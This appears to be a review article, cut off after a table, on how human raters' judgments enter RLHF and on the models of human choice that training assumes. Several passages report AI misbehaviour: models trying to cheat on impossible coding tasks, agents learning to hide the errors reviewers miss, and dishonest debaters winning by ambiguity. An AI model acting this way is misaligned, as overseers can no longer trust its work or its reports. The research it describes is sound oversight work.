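# How AI Alignment Methods Interact with Human Raters

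## What human raters do in AI training, and why their behaviour must be measured

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody knows how to write down what people want as a list of rules, so in many alignment methods, developers show people, called raters, a model's outputs, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

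These methods work only if raters can tell good outputs from bad ones and their answers do not change substantially with how a question is worded. People meet these conditions on some tasks but not on others. Researchers have begun to run experiments to find out which tasks people fall short on, and by how much.

### One judgment, from the rater to the model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. The model writes two outputs. One gives a maximum dose and warns about liver damage, while the other gives no dose and sends the user to a pharmacist. A rater reads the question, both outputs and an instruction such as "choose the less harmful response", then picks the output with the dose. The developer stores the question, the chosen output and the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons.

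*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next steps. If several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their picks, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an output and returns a single number. Using a formula for how people choose, the developer adjusts this network until the chosen output tends to get the higher number across a large set of pairs. Finally, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs that score well.

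Raters never see most of those fresh outputs. A pick about painkillers can therefore affect answers about sleeping pills, and it can do so for the wrong reason. If raters chose the first output because it was longer, the reward model will tend to give long answers high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common variant, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the raters' picks, but the rater's job stays the same.

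### Where human judgments still enter

Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were once the only usable source of feedback for this kind of training. Developers can now replace them on some tasks with a program that checks the output, by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer. On other tasks, a second language model picks the better output.

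Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, while a pair written and labelled by models costs one or two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, spending the same amount on both. Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars. On general helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data for two of the three models, but only after about $13,000 of spending. On summarising Reddit posts, it never caught up. However, a language model graded the results, which may have biased the comparison towards data labelled by another language model.

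Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack the models in tests. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of Gemini's training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and material created by vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention comparisons between outputs.

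People also judge finished models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its scientists, in a blinded comparison, preferred Claude Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of earlier models about 80% of the time. In the tests that developers use on reward models, the source of the labels also varies by subject. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists a test of reasoning, mathematics and coding whose labels come from automatic checks, and a test of general writing whose labels come from individual people.

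Automatic checks have driven progress on reasoning, but many realistic language tasks have no reliable checker, as Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They see reliance on human feedback growing for these tasks. Raters are therefore left with the questions whose answers are hardest to verify, which makes their mistakes hard to verify too.

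### What counts as a rater's mistake

Counting a rater's mistakes requires first defining what the rater was supposed to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' judgment, answering as the designers would if they had the time. A rater may supply evidence about facts, including what a community believes. Or a rater may belong to a representative group and have the authority to help decide how the system should behave, somewhat as a legislator does.

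In the painkiller example, suppose the developer's policy is to send everyone who asks about doses to a pharmacist, but a rater picks the output that gives the figure. If raters extend the developer's judgment, the pick is wrong and the developer can overrule it. If raters supply evidence about harm, the pick is right if users who get the figure come to less harm than users who go away and guess, whatever the policy says, and a developer who thinks otherwise has a reason to reconsider. If the developer wanted evidence about the public's idea of harm, the pick is right when it matches that idea. If raters have authority, no outside standard makes the pick wrong, as long as it rests on a reasonable view of what harm is. Disagreement with the developer is then no longer a sign of error, though the rater may still have misread an output or clicked the wrong button.

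Companies have treated raters in more than one of these ways, often without saying so. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said openly that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. Anthropic's team, also in 2022, mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne suspects that vague instructions leave some raters guessing at company policy while others report their own views, and that this partly explains why raters agree so little. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness data from that year, when chance alone would produce about 50%. A developer can treat the other 37% as error if it wants raters to apply its own judgment, but not if it wants to learn what a divided public thinks, because then the disagreement is part of the answer.

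Coyne advises matching the raters' role to the question. Designers can decide matters of style, but raters should provide evidence about a medication dose and have the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

### Irving and Askell's argument for experiments

Coyne ends by asking for empirical work on how instructions and other design choices affect raters. Irving and Askell had already made the general case for such work in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written when both were at OpenAI. They argue that uncertainty comes from people as well as from machine learning, because people have biases and limited knowledge and so can't answer every question about their values reliably and accurately. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice can take both medical and legal knowledge, and designing the best transit system takes more thinking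 than one person can do. Irving and Askell hold that such questions still have right answers, roughly the ones a person would give with every bias pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time. They concede that this ideal may break down when applied to real people.

Irving and Askell next consider how raters are asked. Raters may answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less well than "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" OpenAI's short announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), gives two examples from psychology. People's judgments of how wrong an action is can change when the word "morally" appears in the question, and people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex. Irving and Askell expect each way of asking to interact differently with people's biases. If they are right, a developer cannot rely on one fixed ranking of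 the ways of asking, because a supporting argument that helps one rater reach a sound conclusion may confirm another's prejudice.

This matters most for methods that try to draw on people's reasoning. Irving and Askell's main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person, the judge, picks the winner. If the judge can check a fact but would not know which fact to check, an honest debater can point to it and help the judge reach an answer they would otherwise have missed. But if the judge welcomes anything that supports an existing belief, a debater trained only to win will supply more of it, and the judge will end up further from the truth. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it. Irving and Askell say that this threshold is "only intuition". There could be a very wide range of ability between judges for whom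 debate clearly fails and those for whom it clearly works, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that strong judges would still fail on many of them.

A simpler procedure has a threshold that anyone can calculate. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes. Let 101 raters answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The procedure is identical in both cases, and its effect flips at 50%. The theorem gives no hint whether real raters, on a real question, stand at 60% or at 40%. (Real raters also share biases, so the assumption of independence fails, and extra votes add less than the formula implies.)

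Machine learning theory leaves the same gap for debate. A theorist can work out what well-trained debaters would do in front of a given judge, but has to assume how that judge behaves. Irving and Askell ran into this problem in an informal trial, where two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, and one of them was lying. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, on another question, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell present these debates among colleagues only as anecdotes, but an analysis that assumes a competent judge would miss the kind of misunderstanding that decided the first one.

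"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed that researchers run such debates with people as both debaters and judges, because the language models of 2019 could not argue about anything complicated. Models now can, so human stand-ins for the debaters matter less. But nobody has a substitute for the human judge that can be assumed accurate without testing.

### The reply from existing psychology

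Psychologists have studied human judgment for decades, and a sceptic could argue, with some justification, that their research already answers our questions about raters. Anchoring, context effects and people's habit of stopping at the first acceptable option surely distort ratings too. More encouragingly, Irving and Askell cite forecasting research in which brief training in probability still improved people's predictions a year or two later.

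In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that researchers have rarely applied cognitive science to the evaluation of open-ended language. They are proposing a workshop, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where two of them work, gives specific examples. In *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, AISI uses established findings to raise open questions about raters. Weighting people's answers by their confidence makes pooled estimates more precise, and AISI asks whether weighting raters' choices the same way would produce a better-aligned model. Time to reflect may improve a judgment, but it also means fewer judgments for the same money, and AISI does not know which effect matters more. People with an AI assistant may ignore it or follow it uncritically. Psychology predicts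 both errors, and a developer needs to know which one a particular assistant will cause.

Two further differences limit what carries over. Irving and Askell note that most social science aims to describe people in everyday life, whereas a developer may train raters, dismiss the poor ones and drop the questions they cannot answer. A bias that persists in everyday life may disappear under those conditions, so older studies may not show whether it affects these raters. Also, a psychologist's test material usually stays the same, whereas in RLHF the outputs change in response to the raters, because training favours whatever they approve of. A bias that is small in a laboratory may become large when a model has thousands of chances to produce outputs that exploit it. Existing psychology is a good guide to which errors to look for, but it does not establish how large they are on this task or whether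 a given remedy removes them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's version of the problem

AISI describes the problem in terms that experimenters can use. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality people could in principle establish, though not at a glance. Raters, who know less about the task than the model does, say which outputs they prefer, and AI systems weaker than the model may advise them. The model is then trained on the raters' answers. AISI asks how to arrange the questions, raters and AI advisers so that the model's outputs are good despite the raters' flaws. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the economist's term for choosing rules that lead imperfect participants to a good result.

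The concern is systematic error, which skews answers in the same direction across raters or questions, so collecting more answers does not remove it. In Coyne's terms, AISI treats raters as evidence, because it assumes there is a fact about quality that they can get right or wrong. This assumption makes it possible to count errors, but it excludes the questions on which raters would have authority.

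AISI also wants researchers to test scalable oversight with human participants. Scalable oversight covers methods, such as debate, meant to let people supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. OpenAI's human studies in 2020 showed the value of such trials by revealing that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. AISI also asks whether small changes in what participants see lead to large changes in the outcome, a question on which it knows of no prior work.

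Flawed human judgment does more harm if AI systems take over alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper co-authored by Irving, examines the plan to have AI agents do the research that developers would use to judge whether their next model is safe. Much of that work has no clear criteria of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. Someone must decide, for example, how well a test of honesty predicts behaviour after release, or how much weight to give ten reassuring studies that share an assumption. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are more likely to be ones reviewers miss. In physics, later experiments expose bad judgments, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds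 the error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this conclusion but do not test it on reviewers. The failures they cite from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, show that agents hand in bad work, though they grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They doubt that better selection and training of reviewers will be enough as the work gets harder. They name two leading candidates for training agents to do such work well, and find unsolved problems in both. A developer could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but without a way to judge the hard task itself, nobody can directly measure whether it has. Or a developer could use scalable oversight to break a hard assessment into smaller ones. Existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine these when their uncertainties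 are correlated, and a person would still have to judge some of them, such as how relevant one experiment is to the safety of one model. They say it is an open question whether people judge these smaller pieces more accurately than the whole.

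## The mathematical models of human judgment that training methods assume

To fit a reward model to raters' picks, a developer needs a preference model, which is a rule that links how good two outputs are to how often people choose each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as the most common basis for a reward model.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

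The rule gives every output a number, its reward. The chance that a person chooses output A over output B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Under this model, people make many mistakes when two outputs are close in quality and few when they are far apart.

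Economists call this rule a binary logit. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it Boltzmann rationality, and they multiply the difference by a number β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0, people choose at random, and as β grows, they pick the better output more reliably. Developers usually use one fixed β for all raters and questions.

A developer sees the choices but not the rewards, so training has to infer the rewards from the choices. For each stored pair, the reward model scores both outputs, and the rule converts the difference in scores into the probability of the rater's choice. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point lower. If 73 of 100 raters pick A over B, the total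 loss is smallest when A scores about 1 point above B.

This calculation depends only on the differences between the answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given question changes none of the predicted choices. Raters' choices can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

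### What the rule takes for granted

A developer who uses this rule assumes that every output has a fixed score on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the rule implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Real choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that circular preferences arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tone in another. The developer also assumes that the scores stay the same each time a person is asked, although people often form a preference only as they answer.

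Circular preferences can not only loosen the fit of a Bradley–Terry model but also reverse its conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers and four answers in two groups, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. Choices between the groups favour the first group on average, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses), but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards give that group the lower average score.

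The rule also assumes that a rater's error rate depends only on the size of the gap. Under this assumption, a rater comparing two poems that differ by 1 point errs as often as a rater comparing two tax calculations that differ by 1 point, and neither is swayed by an answer's length or confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

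Finally, the models assume that raters are interchangeable. Suppose half of them choose A 88% of the time and the other half choose B 88% of the time. Pooled together, the raters choose each output 50% of the time, and the reward model learns that the outputs are equally good, as it would if every rater were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which mix of raters produced them, and that a developer needs rankings of at least three outputs to identify it. Collecting more raters does not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling gives a score that depends on how the developer sampled and combined the choices, not a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same problem.

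There is still a principled argument for the rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work that derives it from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the ways of choosing that earn a given average reward, the rule is the most random, so it assumes the least beyond that average.

### Judging a sequence of steps

When raters compare stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot moving, the developer must also decide how to score a whole clip. The usual score is partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. An alternative is regret, the amount by which the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. The logistic rule can use either score, with lower regret making a clip more likely to be chosen.

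*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driving task. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a van starts 10 moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. In one clip it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, and in the other it drives three moves closer.

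| | Away from the goal, two coins | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 13 | 7 |
| Best total still to come | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Best overall total | 36 | 40 |
| Regret (40 minus the overall total) | 4 | 0 |

The first clip leads by 2 points under partial return, which predicts that 88% of people will choose it. The second clip leads by 4 points under regret, which predicts that 98% will choose that one instead. A developer who assumes partial return and sees people choose the second clip will misjudge what they value, perhaps concluding that they dislike coins.

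*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether partial return or regret better describes people's choices. The researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a similar driving game, with every reward stated as a sum of money, so they knew the reward that people were supposed to apply. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Predicting 50% every time gives an average loss of 0.69. Using partial return lowered the loss to 0.62, and using regret lowered it to 0.57.

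Regret fits better, but neither fits closely. Those losses amount to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. (Some of the shortfall comes from workers who answered "same", since neither model allows for ties.)

The difference mattered most when there were few choices to learn from. Knox and colleagues split the data into small batches and trained a reward on each. With roughly 20 to 90 choices in a batch, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With several hundred or more, both led to near-optimal driving almost every time. This near-tie overstates how well partial return works, because the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to improve its results. Without that round, partial return led to worse driving than moving at random.

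Partial return also has a flaw that more data cannot fix. If each move earned 1 point instead of losing 1, the best plan would be to drive around forever without reaching the goal. But when both clips in a pair have the same number of moves, this change adds the same amount to each clip's total, and the predicted choices stay the same. The developer therefore cannot learn from these comparisons whether people want the van to arrive. Under regret, the predicted choices do change, because a different best plan changes which moves count as mistakes.

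The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true where people lack expertise. It also assumes that people judge decisions by their quality and ignore luck, so they would rate buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even if the ticket won.

The choice between the two models makes little difference for most chatbot training, because raters usually compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models largely coincide in that case, but they expect the difference to matter when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions. Their experiments try to get people to answer as the chosen model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people.

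### Random and systematic error

The logistic rule treats mistakes as random, whichever quantity a developer uses. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer the shorter of two answers. If a poorly designed interface flips 20% of picks at random, the shorter answer's share of picks becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The shorter answer keeps its majority, so collecting more picks makes the right result more certain, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

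Suppose instead that 30% of picks go to the longer answer regardless of what the rater would prefer on reflection, perhaps because length looks like effort. The short answer then gets only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of picks, and collecting more picks makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that raters prefer the longer answer.

Whether errors favor one side matters more than how many picks they affect. Random flips reverse a majority only if they affect more than half of all picks, but a one-sided habit reverses this majority once it affects more than a sixth. The closer the true split, the fewer picks the habit has to affect.

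However, random error can shrink the reward gaps that the model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if errors reduce a 60% majority to 56%, the implied reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. If raters are more careless about medical answers than about style, the reward model will underestimate the differences between medical answers, and training will favor the better ones less strongly.

Training can also enlarge a systematic error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that tracks real acceptability and a part that tracks an irrelevant feature. The paper gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked predictive on the original data.

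### What theory says about a wrong model of people

Mathematical work on how wrong the assumed model can be before the learned reward becomes useless has mostly studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their actions instead of their comparisons. The Boltzmann rule plays the same role there, and picking one of two outputs is like taking an action in a single-step task.

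*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which departures from the rule are harmless when data are unlimited. If people are simply noisier or more consistent than the developer assumed, the inferred reward still ranks every course of action correctly. If their errors follow some other pattern but they still take the best action more often than any other, the inferred reward at least identifies that action. This second condition holds for raters who flip 20% of their picks at random, because they still pick the short answer most of the time, but not for raters who lean towards longer answers.

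In tasks with several steps, the developer must also assume how heavily people discount the future and what they expect their actions to cause. Skalse and Abate showed that if either assumption is wrong, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward will identify the best actions, though they presumed that a slight error would do little harm. They retracted that view two years later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that even a tiny error in the discount rate can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

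Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved a worst case, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the developer assumes and the inferred reward is still badly wrong. But this case requires an adversary to distort the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the developer observes. Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues showed that the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Roughly, the condition is that once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never switches them back.

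The researchers then tested whether this holds for ordinary biases. They gave simulated players in grid worlds and a moon-landing game biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in their control, and found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers changed their model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people.

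Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the distance between the numbers that define each reward. Doubling every reward changes those numbers a lot without changing any decision, and reversing the sign of a very small reward reverses every decision while barely changing the numbers. Skalse and Abate also object that nobody has established whether the smoothness condition usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and warn that someone who relies on their bound where the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

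The two pairs of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what a developer can guarantee for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens under plausible biases. The second question is closer to practice, and the evidence on it suggests that a better model of people usually gives a better reward. But that evidence comes from games, with one small group of human players, and none of it involves raters comparing text.

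The standard model also treats a biased person as merely noisy, which can make its inferences worse than the initial guess made before seeing any behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, sometimes found this when they simulated people with a range of biases. They used simulations because an experimenter cannot observe a real person's true reward. Identifying the right kind of bias often helped a great deal, even when the model had the bias's strength wrong.

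Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can be informative if the developer models it correctly. In their driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so watching them removed almost none of the uncertainty about which of four possible rewards they had. Short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, but not if they cared less, so watching them removed about half of the uncertainty.

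Researchers use simple models of human judgment because they keep learning tractable, as Lindner and El-Assady (2022) concede in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. They argue that a realistic model would have to vary with the person, the setting and time, since an expert judges differently from a novice and a tired rater differently from a fresh one, but they offer no such model. Developers also can't simply learn raters' biases from the same choices they use to infer raters' preferences. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of choosing from one set of behaviour. For example, a rater who picks the longer answer may like detail or may have been fooled by the length, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

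### Adjusting the rationality parameter

A 2026 proposal gets the missing information from a second language model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have this model estimate, for each pick, the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced it. They then give each pick its own rationality parameter:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so the formula works almost like a switch. A pick with D = 0.2 gets a β of nearly 1 and counts almost in full, while a pick with D = 0.6 gets a β of about 0.002, and the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

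Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. They simulated raters who picked the wrong answer three times for every time they picked the right one, then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on those choices. With any fixed β between 0.1 and 1, the trained model answered correctly about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

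Every fixed value of β fails, as the theory predicts. A constant β rescales the reward, but three quarters of the picks still favour the wrong answer. Adjusting β by question does not work either. In a smaller experiment, a version based only on whether the question was likely to provoke bias scored 9.4%, while a version that used the chosen answer scored 54.6%. The method needs to discard the biased picks and keep those of people who resisted the bias.

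Its success therefore depends on how well the second model detects bias. Compared with a fixed β, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that this model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to set the threshold and to correct the second model on biases where it tended to be wrong. Such answers may not exist for the hard, open-ended questions on which developers most need human raters.

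A low β also describes bias poorly, because it implies that the rater chooses almost at random, when a biased rater leans in a particular direction. The method discards the suspect choice instead of inferring what it reveals, so it loses the extra information that Chan and colleagues found in well-understood biases.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices. They reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable if raters are supplying evidence about a fact, but much weaker if raters have, in Coyne's terms, the authority to decide.

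### Whether a simple wrong model is good enough

*From Approximation to Emergence* defends the Bradley–Terry rule as "deliberately minimal". On this view, nobody believes that human values are a single number passed through a logistic curve, and the rule is useful because it gives developers a simple loss to minimise. Several results above support this. Random errors leave the majority intact, a wrong rationality parameter does not change the ranking, and in the driving game even the worse-fitting model led to near-optimal driving once it had enough choices.

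The defence holds as long as most raters pick the output they would prefer on reflection. It fails when they share a habit strong enough to change the majority, and this failure can't be detected from how well the model fits their choices. Raters might, for example, judge every answer by its quality but reliably add 0.73 points to the longer one, which is enough to cut a shorter answer's share of the votes from 60% to 42%. Their choices are never circular, and they err less as the gap between two answers grows, just as Bradley and Terry's rule requires. A reward model that can measure length will therefore learn the wrong reward while predicting their future choices very well.

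A developer can discover this only on tasks where the right answer is already known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain people's behaviour when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Knox and colleagues worked with known rewards by teaching them to people before asking for their choices. For raters of text, the nearest equivalent is a set of questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the raters do not.

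## Whether a rater's answer reports a preference

Many of the questions developers ask raters have no known answer, such as which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. In these cases, developers treat the rater's choice as a report of what the rater prefers. The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that this preference existed before anyone asked. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that it often didn't. They want developers to check whether answers report preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

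### Answers with no opinion behind them

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on several issues people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. If so, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, and their second answer should not predict their third. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the data fitted this prediction almost perfectly. The fit was also close on other questions, though some people may really have changed their minds on those.

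Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The spread of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "don't know" as an option, but a rater who has to choose between two outputs can't give that answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues take their example from AI rating from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. One participant sent "Hello" on three occasions, received the same polite offer of help each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues cannot think of any preference that would produce those scores.

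A less dramatic explanation is that PRISM participants scored each opening reply beside up to three others, so the same greeting could have looked poor next to a warmer one and excellent next to a broken one. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's scores.

### Preferences put together while answering

People can also form a preference while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize (say, a 90% chance of $10), and the other a poor chance of a large one (say, a 20% chance of $50). People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the risky one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price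 start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, so the size of the prize counts for more than in a choice.

Both answers tell us something, since people do care about both the odds and the prize. But nobody can say which bet these people preferred before the question made one feature stand out. Slovic later argued that this is common, and that people often have no complete ranking in mind. In PRISM, one participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the model's neutral reply 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply looked balanced the first time and evasive the next.

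A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison with the bets. It brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, who talked with four models side by side and then judged the conversations in several ways. In 68.8% of trials, the conversation a participant scored highest was also the one they ranked first. In 72.3%, the model they scored highest was also the one they would pay most to subscribe to. Two random picks out of four would match 25% of the time, so participants' favourites were far from arbitrary. But a developer who asked for scores instead of rankings would have recorded a different winner in almost a third of trials.

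The same participants seemed much steadier about general principles. Two years earlier, they had each written a few sentences on how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. This is a lenient test, because approving a sensible statement is easier than producing the same one again. When Kirk and colleagues let participants edit their statements, 47% did, although most edits were small.

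### The same word, read differently

A rater can have a firm preference and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. They apply an idea from psychological testing, that a test is useful for comparing people only if its items measure the same thing in each group. This property is called measurement invariance, and Vandenberg and Lance (2000) is a standard reference on it.

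In the painkiller example, a rater who thinks "helpful" means informative picks the output with the dose, while one who thinks it means keeping the user safe may pick the referral to a pharmacist. Each would probably make the same pick next week, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret the word differently. A developer could instead interview raters, or look for single questions on which groups of raters disagree even though they answer the other questions alike.

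If raters disagree because they have different values, a developer might train a model to adapt to each user, but if they disagree because they read the instruction differently, the developer should rewrite the instruction. PRISM gave participants no definition of a good reply so that they would apply their own standards, and its data therefore contain both kinds of disagreement.

### Testing answers for consistency

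Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes, and measurement artifacts (answers caused by confusion or inattention). To tell them apart, they propose repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. A rater's consistency is the share of these repeats that get the same answer. On a 100-point scale, two scores within 15 points of each other count as the same.

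Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical prompts where the same person had rated the replies. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 had identical replies. In the other 71, the participant may have been scoring a better or worse reply. In 44 of the 65, the replies also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified these 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average.

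| Category | Cases | Average gap | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | Improve the elicitation, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Use for training |

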